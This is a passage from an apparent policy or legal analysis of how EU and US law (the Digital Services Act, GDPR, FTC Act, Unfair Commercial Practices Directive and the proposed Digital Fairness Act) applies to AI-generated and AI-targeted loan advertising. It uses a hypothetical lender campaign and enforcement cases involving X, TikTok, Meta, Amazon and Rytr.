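Article 26 covers the parameters "used to determine the recipient", which seem to include the delivery system's estimates as well as the lender's settings. Recital 68 supports this reading, since it calls for "meaningful explanations of the logic used", including the main profiling criteria. If a single signal changed the outcome, as it did for the borrower, the platform should be able to name it. For many other advertisements, it may be fair for the platform to answer that its model combines thousands of signals and has no short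 list of main ones.

An explanation that mentioned the borrower's taps on debt advertisements might make her a little warier, but it would not help her judge whether an application really stops debt collection.

### Profiling that the Act bans

*Profiling* means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her health or her interests. Article 26 bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with *special categories* of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal ground for using the data, such as the user's consent.

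Debt is not one of the special categories of data that platforms are banned from using to target advertisements. A platform may therefore identify people who are probably in arrears and show them loan advertisements, unless another law, such as Article 5 of the AI Act, forbids it. But data about debt can also count as health data, because the EU's Court of Justice treats data as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. If the software picked out people who had been reading about the cost of cancer treatment, the ban would probably apply. However, a large model can learn such a pattern without anyone labelling it as health data, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

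Article 28 goes further and bans all advertising based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The platform may still match advertisements to the content of a page. The Act doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, and the EDPB says that Article 28 alone does not justify storing people's ages permanently. A 16-year-old who has claimed to be 20 may therefore keep receiving profiled advertisements.

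### The loan campaign's repository entry

According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, Article 39 requires platforms to let people search their advertisement repositories by several criteria at once and to let software query the repositories directly. The platform must keep each entry until a year after it last showed the advertisement. The entry may not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisement.

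Suppose the lender runs its campaign in Germany and Austria through an agency. The delivery loop works as in the earlier example, for five rounds of 100,000 impressions, and every impression reaches a different person. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists the information that Article 39 requires. For one of the four false variants, it would look like this:

| Required information | Entry for the false variant |
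|---|---|
| Content, product and subject | A photograph of a customer; "One loan, one monthly payment. Apply today and debt collection stops"; debt-consolidation loan |
| On whose behalf | The lender |
| Who paid, if different | The agency |
| Period | 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Groups the advertisement was meant to reach or exclude, and the main criteria | Adults in Germany and Austria; no exclusions |
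| Posts that users have declared as commercial | Not applicable |
| People reached, in total and by country | 30,280: 27,000 in Germany and 3,280 in Austria |

This is much better than having no record, because anyone can read the false sentence and see who is behind it, even if the platform never showed them the advertisement. Each false variant would have reached about 30,300 people and each truthful one about 1,900, so a researcher who sorted the 200 entries by reach would find the four false ones at the top.

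However, that works only if the platform creates a separate entry for each variant. Article 39 refers to "an advertisement" and does not specify whether 200 variants count as one advertisement or 200. If the platform published a single entry with one variant picked at random, that variant would have a 98% chance of being truthful. Software like Google's AI Max, which can adapt an advertisement's wording to a search, makes the problem harder because it may produce far more than 200 variants.

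### What the entry leaves out

Article 39 does not require the entry to identify the model that wrote the variant, or even to show that a model was used. If the vendor's tool wrote the same false promise into ads for 50 lenders, a researcher would find 50 companies using similar sentences and could only guess that they shared a supplier. The machine-readable marks the AI Act requires could help, but only if they remain in the copy the platform publishes.

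The repository also contains only advertisements that ran. If the tool's filter had rejected 30 other false drafts before the lender received its 200 variants, those drafts would be useful evidence of how often the model makes false claims, but only the vendor would have them.

Platforms don't have to publish what the delivery system was optimising for, how many people clicked or what the advertiser spent. The researcher who found the false variants at the top of the list therefore could not tell whether people had clicked on them more often or the lender had spent more on them.

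The most serious omission is a description of the people the delivery system selected. Article 39 covers the groups that the advertisement was *intended* to reach. In the earlier comparison, concentrating delivery on people in arrears raised the expected number of serious losses twelvefold. If the lender had chosen "adults" as its audience in both cases, and the software had produced the concentration, the two entries would describe the audience identically. Neither would mention the people the software passed over or the debt charity that lost the auction.

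Even the information that the Act requires can disappear. If a platform removes an advertisement because it seems illegal or breaks the platform's own rules, Article 39 requires the platform to replace the content and the names of the advertiser and payer in the archive entry with the reasons for the removal. This prevents the archive from spreading illegal material, but once the platform had removed the lender's false variants, a researcher could no longer read them there or find out whose they were. For variants that the platform never removes, the one-year limit may be too short, because a borrower who ignores a letter from the court may not discover the damage until the entry has gone.

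### Advertisements that need no entry

Much marketing falls outside these rules. The Act defines an advertisement as a message that an online platform presents in return for payment, and an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public. Email does not fit that definition, so a promotional email to millions of people would produce neither a repository entry nor an explanation under Article 26.

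A retailer's website isn't a platform if it sells only the retailer's own goods, however much AI decides what each visitor sees, but one that also hosts other sellers, as Amazon's does, is. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform. Amazon must therefore include sellers' paid listings in an advertisement repository, but not its unpaid recommendations of its own products.

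Platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU don't need a repository. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally also exempt from Article 26. Article 39 covers advertisements that a very large platform presents on its own interface, so if Google's software places the lender's banner on a newspaper's website, the Act probably doesn't require Google to publish an entry for it.

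But the list of very large services is growing. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. All three have until the end of December to comply, so any advertisements they show in the EU will need repository entries by then.

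### Enforcement against X and TikTok

*Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) describes the Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million imposed on the social network X on 5 December 2025 for three breaches. X broke the Act's rule on deceptive design by selling blue checkmarks that misled users about whose identity it had verified. It also obstructed researchers' access to public data. The third breach concerned its advertisement repository, which lacked clear information about what advertisements contained and who had paid for them, and had barriers that made it hard to use. Without those two fields, the entry for the false loan variant would show that it reached 30,280 people, but not what it said or who paid for it.

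X had 90 working days to address the failings in its repository and data access (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission approved the company's plan to correct them in July 2026 (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). That approval does not show that the repository works yet, and the Commission does not appear to have fined any other platform over its repository since.

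TikTok avoided a fine by making promises. The Commission had tested its tools and studied internal documents, and in May 2025 it reached the preliminary view that the public could not search TikTok's repository properly, as Lacourt (2025), in *European Commission preliminarily findings*, reports. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted four binding commitments from TikTok, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* sets out:

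- TikTok will publish the whole advertisement as it appears in users' feeds, including the addresses it links to.
- It will add information to the repository within 24 hours.
- It will publish the targeting criteria that the advertiser selected, along with totals for the people reached by gender, age group and EU country.
- It will add search options and filters.

The deadlines ranged from two to twelve months, depending on the commitment, so the last fell at the beginning of December 2026.

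The figures for gender and age go beyond what the wording of Article 39 requires, and they provide some evidence about delivery. If the haulage firm from the earlier example targeted every adult on TikTok and 90% of the people reached were men, anyone could see the imbalance. That would give a researcher a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the software caused the imbalance, because TikTok's users in that area might be mostly men. The figures wouldn't help with the loan campaign, since they don't distinguish people in arrears from everyone else.

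These commitments bind only TikTok. For the other platforms, the Commission is preparing technical guidelines on repositories and invited evidence until 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The guidelines could usefully settle whether each variant needs its own entry.

National bodies have also found shortcomings in the repositories. Arcom, the French media and digital regulator, published an analysis of them on 17 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026). Satellifacts' *Arcom : appel à renforcer l’effectivité des registres publicitaires prévus par le DSA* (2026) reports that Arcom called for the repositories to become more effective. Only the Commission can enforce Article 39, so Arcom can't fine a very large platform under it. In Austria, ÖIAT's *Advertising Libraries* (2026),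 a policy paper from an institute for applied telecommunications, compared four platforms. All four formally met the basic requirements, with a public archive, a programming interface and no personal data about viewers, but their search tools varied, with Meta and TikTok offering the most options.

The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes more broadly that the Act has so far failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' measures to stop their advertising systems from harming people work. Even a complete repository could hardly show that by itself. It records which advertisements ran, but a regulator would also need to know what the platform's checks had caught and missed.

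### Scam advertisements in Meta's library

A public archive can also change how a platform behaves, though not always as lawmakers hoped. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints a Reuters investigation, published on 31 December 2025 and based on internal Meta documents. Japanese regulators had been searching Meta's public archive, the Ad Library, for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

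Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent advertisements in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". In one week the staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements, with none on the last four days. Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for use in other markets, including Europe.

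Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company had removed the scams from its systems altogether. Stone said that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that each deletion protected people from a real scam, but the searches no longer measured how many scams remained. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual keywords find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators see a fall of 100%, although the total has fallen by only 5%. Regulators could avoid this error by drawing random samples through the programming interface, or by changing their keywords without telling the platform.

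The documents also show that after Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, fraudulent advertisements became rarer there, but Meta's software showed the advertisements blocked there more often to people in other countries. If one EU country introduced a similar rule, the repositories' figures for reach by country might reveal such a shift, provided the advertisements stayed archived long enough for someone to compare them.

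On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. The case concerns how Meta assesses and reduces risks, not its advertisement library, and Meta can still respond before any final decision.

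### Stricter rules for political advertising

EU lawmakers have shown that they can require disclosures about delivery. Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, treats delivery separately from targeting. It describes *ad-delivery techniques* as optimisation that uses personal data to increase an advertisement's circulation, reach or visibility, and notes that their effect can differ from what the sponsor intended. This happens, for example, when a lender asks to reach adults and the software selects people in debt.

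Anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver a political advertisement online must disclose the main parameters, the kinds of data used and whether an AI system did the targeting or delivery. People must also have explicitly consented to the use of their data for political advertising. The regulation also covers more of the companies involved in advertising than Article 39 does. As the French Sénat points out, its "service providers" range from consultancies and advertising agencies to advertising technology networks and data brokers.

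For a commercial advertisement, disclosing the parameters and kinds of data used would be far more useful than stating only that AI helped deliver it. If this regulation covered loans, the borrower's notice might have to mention that she tapped on advertisements about debt.

Few people in the EU have seen such a notice from Google or Meta, the two largest sellers of online advertising, because both stopped carrying political advertising there. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, both citing legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. In a statement quoted in a presentation published by the French college Cnam (2025), Meta stressed that people and candidates could still post about politics. The presentation calls for platforms that ban political advertisements to moderate them properly, since some advertisers will not declare theirs.

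Critics of stricter rules could cite this as a warning that platforms will withdraw instead of explaining themselves. But the threat is less credible for commercial advertising, because Meta and Google earn most of their income from advertisements for ordinary products and only a small part from political ones.

### Asking the platform directly

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to an explanation of purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask the company that made the decision for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

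In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice explained in February 2025 what such an answer must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of which personal data had affected the result and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but providing a mathematical formula would not. If a company objects that the answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

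A platform could similarly tell the borrower that if she had not tapped advertisements about debt, the lender would have lost the auction and she would have seen the shoe shop's advertisement instead. That is a much better explanation than "the advertiser wants to reach adults in Germany".

But she can seldom demand it, because one advertisement rarely has a significant effect on anyone. In guidelines from 2018, the data protection authorities described a possible exception, in which someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans and takes on more debt as a result. The EDPB now says it can't exclude that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is a decision of this kind, notably if the consequences can be serious. A borrower in arrears might therefore succeed, but she would first have to show how advertisements she barely remembers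 affected her.

The ordinary right to a copy of one's personal data may be more useful to the borrower, since it doesn't depend on an automated decision or a significant effect. A record that the platform showed variant 137 to her account is arguably data about her, and it could prove what the lender had promised. But she would have to ask before the platform deleted the record, and the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

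## Dark patterns and unfair practices in US and EU consumer law

Under consumer law, an authority can act against the lender over the false sentence, whatever software wrote it. Consumer law also covers *dark patterns*, designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct people so that they make choices they otherwise would not. The best-known case concerns Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes free delivery and video.

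### Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued Amazon, alleging that it used confusing screens to enroll millions of people in Prime without their consent. To decline, shoppers had to press a button labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made refusing sound foolish. Cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to the complaint. In internal documents, Amazon staff called subscription driving "a bit of a shady world" and described leading people into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

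The FTC relied partly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. Each has its own test:

- A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that is material, meaning likely to affect their choice.
- A practice is *unfair* if it does people substantial injury, or probably will, if they have no reasonable way of avoiding that injury, and if the practice's benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

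The FTC also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). This law requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. ROSCA let the FTC seek a civil penalty, which it generally can't do for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge decided part of the case. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025), the judge ruled that ROSCA applies to Prime, that Amazon broke it by collecting payment details before disclosing all the material terms, and that two executives had the authority to control the sign-up and cancellation process. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime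 Memberships* (2025) reports that the judge also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague.

The violation the judge found concerned the order in which Amazon disclosed terms and took payment details. The jury was to decide whether the screens manipulated people, but the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial. The case is therefore a weaker precedent on dark patterns than the size of the settlement suggests. Amazon neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations, and said it had "always followed the law" in a statement quoted in PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*.

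Amazon agreed to a judgment of $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and a $1.5 billion fund for refunds of up to $51 a person. The FTC calls this "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people, but the fund comes to about $43 each, and someone who paid for Prime for a year without noticing would get back only part of the money. Amazon recovers whatever remains in the fund if at least $1 billion has gone to customers, so the settlement could cost it closer to $2 billion.

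The order requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, to show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page, and to let people cancel through the same medium they used to join. Amazon said it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

A less noticed part of the order requires Amazon, for five years, to save a digital version of "each unique page or screen" in its US sign-up and cancellation processes, for all devices and applications. The copies must include whatever appears when a customer clicks a link or moves the pointer over something. Amazon must keep each copy for five years so the FTC can check what customers saw.

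The FTC's 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. In July 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that US law requires for rules with large economic effects. The court did not decide whether the FTC may impose such a rule.

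Since the ruling, the FTC has continued to bring individual cases under ROSCA, and it reached the Amazon settlement two months later. In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition to revive the rule, and in early 2026 it began work on a replacement. Under the settlement, any new rule would replace the order's requirements for Amazon's screens, so a weak rule could loosen Amazon's obligations.

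### Screens that change for every viewer

Amazon had several sign-up pages, but many people saw each one in the same form. An investigator could open a page, photograph it, count the clicks and show it to a jury, which could judge whether the button was confusing.

Generated advertisements are harder to reproduce. Suppose a tool generates a new loan advertisement for every viewer, and 2% of them contain a false claim. An investigator who loads 50 advertisements has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false one. Finding one would show that the tool generates false claims, but not what a particular borrower read. The investigator also has a different browsing history, so the tool might never show her the kind of advertisement it generated for someone in debt.

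A record-keeping duty like Amazon's would solve part of this problem at little cost. If each advertisement is half a megabyte, 100,000 would fill 50 gigabytes, which a company can store for a few dollars a month. But the order binds only Amazon, and the FTC obtained it only after two years of litigation. The order also covers the pages themselves but not which customer saw which version.

The original loan campaign is an intermediate case. It has only 200 variants, and the lender's account probably contains all of them, so the FTC could demand copies. The problem becomes serious when software generates each text just before showing it and nobody saves it.

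### The loan campaign under the two US tests

Suppose the lender runs the campaign in the United States and is not a bank, since the FTC has no authority over banks. The promise "Apply today and debt collection stops" clearly meets the deception test. It is false, and someone whom collectors phone every day could reasonably believe it and apply as a result. If the campaign targets people in arrears, the FTC considers how a reasonable person in that group would understand the promise.

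The FTC does not have to prove that the lender meant to deceive anyone or that a borrower lost money. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. The lender can hardly have a reasonable basis for a claim that nobody there has read, so its case is weaker because its employee checked only 20 variants.

Unfairness is harder to judge, because the result depends on how the FTC defines the practice. Suppose it defines the practice as publishing 200 variants after reading 20. The benefit is about an hour of saved work, perhaps $40. For the injury, the earlier illustration assumed one serious loss for every thousand times that someone in arrears sees a false variant. If each loss costs the borrower $2,000, a campaign of 100,000 impressions has these results:

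| Delivery | Expected serious losses | Expected cost to borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 0.1 | $200 |
| Mostly people in arrears | 1.2 | $2,400 |
| Mostly people in arrears, after four adjustments | 37 | $74,000 |

The expected cost exceeds the saving in every row, but the injury must also be substantial. An expected cost of $74,000 across a whole campaign probably is substantial, while $200 probably isn't. The FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, so it could pursue a system that tricks 5 million people out of $2 each. Article 5 of the AI Act probably doesn't cover such a system.

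The lender's best defence is that borrowers could have avoided the injury. A woman who ignores a letter from a court has been warned, and she could have called the court or her creditor. The FTC would answer that the lender had given her a reason to think the letter no longer mattered. It would probably avoid this dispute by charging deception, which it can do for every row of the table.

The ban on unfair practices matters more when all 200 variants are truthful but the loan is ruinously expensive and the software targets mainly people who are behind on their payments. Even then, the lender could argue that borrowers could have read the price and declined.

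In the United States, the platform also has a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for content that others supply, including the lender's false variants. It does not cover content that the service helped to create, so the defence is much weaker if the platform's own AI added the false line.

### Rytr and the maker of the tool

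The FTC has tried to hold Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, responsible for what its customers might do with the tool. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, explained in her dissent that the tool has 43 "use cases", such as emails and product descriptions (Holyoak, 2024). One use case generated reviews and testimonials. A customer could enter a few generic details and get any number of reviews.

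In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, alleged that offering Rytr's review tool was unfair because consumers could not tell the fake reviews from real ones and so could not avoid being misled. It also alleged that Rytr gave its customers the *means and instrumentalities* of deception, a theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping others to deceive. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the FTC then believed the tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post large numbers of fake reviews.

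Rytr settled, and the order banned it from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials. The commissioners approved the case three to two, according to the National Law Review.

Holyoak objected to the unfairness charge, arguing that the complaint did not show that anyone had posted the drafts or that consumers were injured. She also argued that the FTC gave too little weight to the tool's benefits, such as helping honest customers write about their own experiences. Andrew Ferguson, the other dissenter, objected to the deception charge (Ferguson, 2024). He argued that Rytr itself had made no false statement to consumers and that the FTC's theory would also cover "pencils, paper, printers" (quoted in Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*).

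Holyoak's point about evidence is strong, since a ban on a whole kind of product should rest on more than possible misuse. The comparison with pencils is less convincing. Unlike a pencil, a tool that writes a specific hotel review from generic input has to add details the user didn't provide, even if the user never stayed at the hotel.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. The only two remaining commissioners, Mark Meador and Ferguson, who was by then chairman, both voted in favour. The FTC said that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under that plan, the FTC had to review its existing orders, and this was the first one it set aside as a result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr agreed to the decision. No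 court ruled on the case, so a future Commission could revive the 2024 theory.

The decision also lists situations in which a supplier can still be liable. As Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* summarises them, they are:

1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it to deceive consumers.
2. The product or service is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

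The vendor of the lender's advertising tool could be in a worse position than Rytr. Rytr could not know whether a generated review was false, because the customer might have had the experience it described. The promise about debt collection, however, is false whichever lender publishes it. The vendor's tool generated that promise as finished marketing copy for the lender, which looks like the first situation on the list.

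The vendor would reply that it supplied a tool, that the lender chose which drafts to publish, and that it has never seen the four sentences. That may be true of one campaign, but if its records contain the same promise in drafts for 50 lenders, it has reason to know that its customers will deceive people. It is less clear whether a vendor can avoid liability by not looking at its records, though the words "reason to know" suggest that deliberate ignorance won't always protect it.

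For now, the FTC seems more interested in the companies that publish. About half an hour after announcing the Rytr decision, it said it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its ban on fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets this as a shift in focus from the technology to the person who posts the review. Under that approach, the FTC would pursue the lender and leave the vendor alone unless it had evidence of what the vendor knew.

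### Questioning companies that consumers never meet

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC gather such evidence by ordering companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it does not suspect a violation. In July 2024 it used this power to study *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to set different prices for different people.

The FTC sent orders to eight firms that help other businesses set prices or decide what to offer which customers, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey and less familiar software companies such as PROS, Revionics and Bloomreach. Shoppers might recognise some of the names but would not know that these firms had anything to do with the prices they see. The FTC asked the firms what products they sold, where their data came from, who their customers were and how the products affected prices.

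The FTC published initial findings in January 2025. The firms could use data ranging from a person's location to their mouse movements on a web page, and those whose documents the FTC had reviewed worked with at least 250 businesses. To protect confidential information, the FTC used hypothetical examples. In one, a system infers that a shopper is a new parent and shows her the more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings are therefore stronger evidence of what the software can do than of how any shop used it. Ferguson and Holyoak voted against publishing them at that stage, objecting that the study was unfinished.

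A Section 6(b) study would suit back-end marketing systems well. The FTC could ask ten vendors of advertising tools how often their filters reject false financial claims, whether they train on clicks, and what they do when the same falsehood appears for several customers. The borrower has no contact with these companies, so she can't complain about them, and no public archive contains the rejected drafts. However, the study would only produce information, and the FTC would still have to bring a case or write a rule to stop a practice.

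### The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The main EU law on misleading advertising is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has turned into national law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, in its introduction to the proposed replacement, that the directive applies before, during and after a purchase and covers all types of traders that target EU consumers, including those based outside the EU.

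The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices and lists some that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. A general clause bans other practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' economic behaviour. An advertisement that contains false information, or that deceives the average consumer even with correct information, is misleading if it is likely to lead her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as applying for a loan.

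In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency whose brochure said that some hotels could be booked only through the agency. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise. The Court held that the brochure could be misleading even though the agency had done everything it reasonably could. A lender whose AI-written advertisement contains a false sentence therefore can't defend that sentence by showing that it checked a sensible sample of its advertisements or bought a reputable tool.

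In 2015 the Court ruled on a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation to that date, and the company billed him for another month. The Court held that wrong information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional and cost him little. An advertisement that software writes for one person and shows once can therefore break the law. It is hard to prove what such an advertisement contained, although an authority can require the trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate.

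The directive is less effective when software targets people in arrears with truthful advertisements for an expensive loan. Exploiting a serious misfortune can count towards an aggressive practice, but only if the trader knows of the misfortune and uses it to influence the consumer. A lender that sees only totals may not know that most of its audience is in arrears. An advertisement is also harder to call aggressive because it puts less pressure on people than a salesman who refuses to leave.

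The lender is clearly a trader under the directive, and so is an agency that acts on its behalf. Whether a platform is one is less clear. In another judgment from 2013, the Court refused to apply the directive to the publisher of a free newspaper that had not properly labelled paid articles, largely because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and not the newspaper. A platform could compare itself to that publisher, though a newspaper doesn't choose which readers see each advertisement. If the platform's AI wrote the false line for the lender, an authority could argue that the platform was acting on the lender's behalf. The contract between them can't remove that responsibility towards consumers.

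Consumer law is hardest to apply to the tool maker, because it sells software to businesses rather than to borrowers. An authority would have to argue that a company whose software writes a lender's advertisements is acting on the lender's behalf. That argument seems weak if the lender reviews and publishes the advertisements itself.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes two large limits that keep this from being a general ban on dark patterns. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, so it does not cover the page where a lender collects applications. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers.

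The second limit excludes most dark patterns aimed at shoppers from Article 25, since the directive covers practices connected with selling to consumers. Article 25 still has some force, and X was fined under it for its misleading blue checkmarks. But X had designed that feature for its own interface, whereas a false sentence in the lender's advertisement is the lender's content, and the directive covers it anyway.

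### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the directive and add rules for digital markets. In December 2026 it was still a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states can change or reject. It would start to apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time.

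Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would close the gap that Article 25 leaves for ordinary companies. The ban doesn't depend on intent, so it could cover a page that software redesigns for each visitor until more of them press "Apply". It is less clear whether a single advertisement in a platform's feed counts as an interface that the lender designs.

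An annex lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. They include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The EU plan would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026).

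With a list of banned practices, authorities do not have to argue at length about whether a familiar trick is unfair. The list is less useful against software that tries thousands of designs and keeps the ones people click, because those designs may not be on it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that businesses that depend on engagement have incentives that predictably lead to manipulative designs. If so, new ones will keep appearing. The Commission could add them to the list without a new law, and the general ban would apply in the meantime. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list but want it to cover offline practices too.

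Article 12 of the proposal would essentially extend the Digital Services Act's two bans on profiled advertising, which protect minors and special categories of data, to traders that aren't platforms. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 omits it. That ban might have covered software that finds people in arrears and shows them ads for ruinous loans.

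A new definition of vulnerability could give people in debt some protection. The directive currently describes vulnerable groups by infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues consider this progress because it recognises that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough".

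Both have a point. The new wording fits someone facing a court case over her debts better than the old list does. But a woman who is two payments behind may be thinking clearly and still be the person most likely to tap an expensive offer. Under the new wording, an authority would have to show that her situation was grave enough to impair her judgment.

A companion law would let the Commission itself investigate the most widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. That could matter for a platform's advertising tools, which work the same way across the EU. National authorities would probably still handle a lender that advertises only in Germany and Austria.

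### Who can be pursued

The table shows which companies in the loan campaign an authority could pursue under each law. For the Digital Fairness Act, it assumes that the proposal passes unchanged.

| Law | Lender | Platform | Maker of the writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Yes | Difficult, unless its own AI wrote the claim | Possibly, if it supplied deceptive copy or had reason to know of the deception |
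| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes, even for an honest mistake | Uncertain, but more likely if its AI wrote the claim | Unlikely |
| Article 25, Digital Services Act | No | Only for its own interface, and only where the directive and the GDPR don't apply | No |
| Digital Fairness Act | Yes, including for its application page | Yes for its own interface, uncertain for the lender's claims | Unlikely |

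The Digital Fairness Act assigns responsibility along a supply chain in one case. Under Article 11, a brand that pays influencers must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that they follow the rules on influencer marketing. An equivalent rule for companies that use marketing software would add little, because the lender is already responsible for the false promise in its advertisement. A duty on the tool maker could do more, since one correction to its software might remove the same promise from 50 lenders' advertisements.

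## What AI developers test for and what they can see

A correction by the developer of the general-purpose model could reach even more advertisements, because many companies' marketing tools can run on the same model. Developers of the most advanced models already test them for dangerous abilities before release. Since July 2025, an EU code has listed manipulation among the risks they should assess.

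### Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains how to meet those duties. This code is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content. Developers must meet the duties whether or not they sign the code, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

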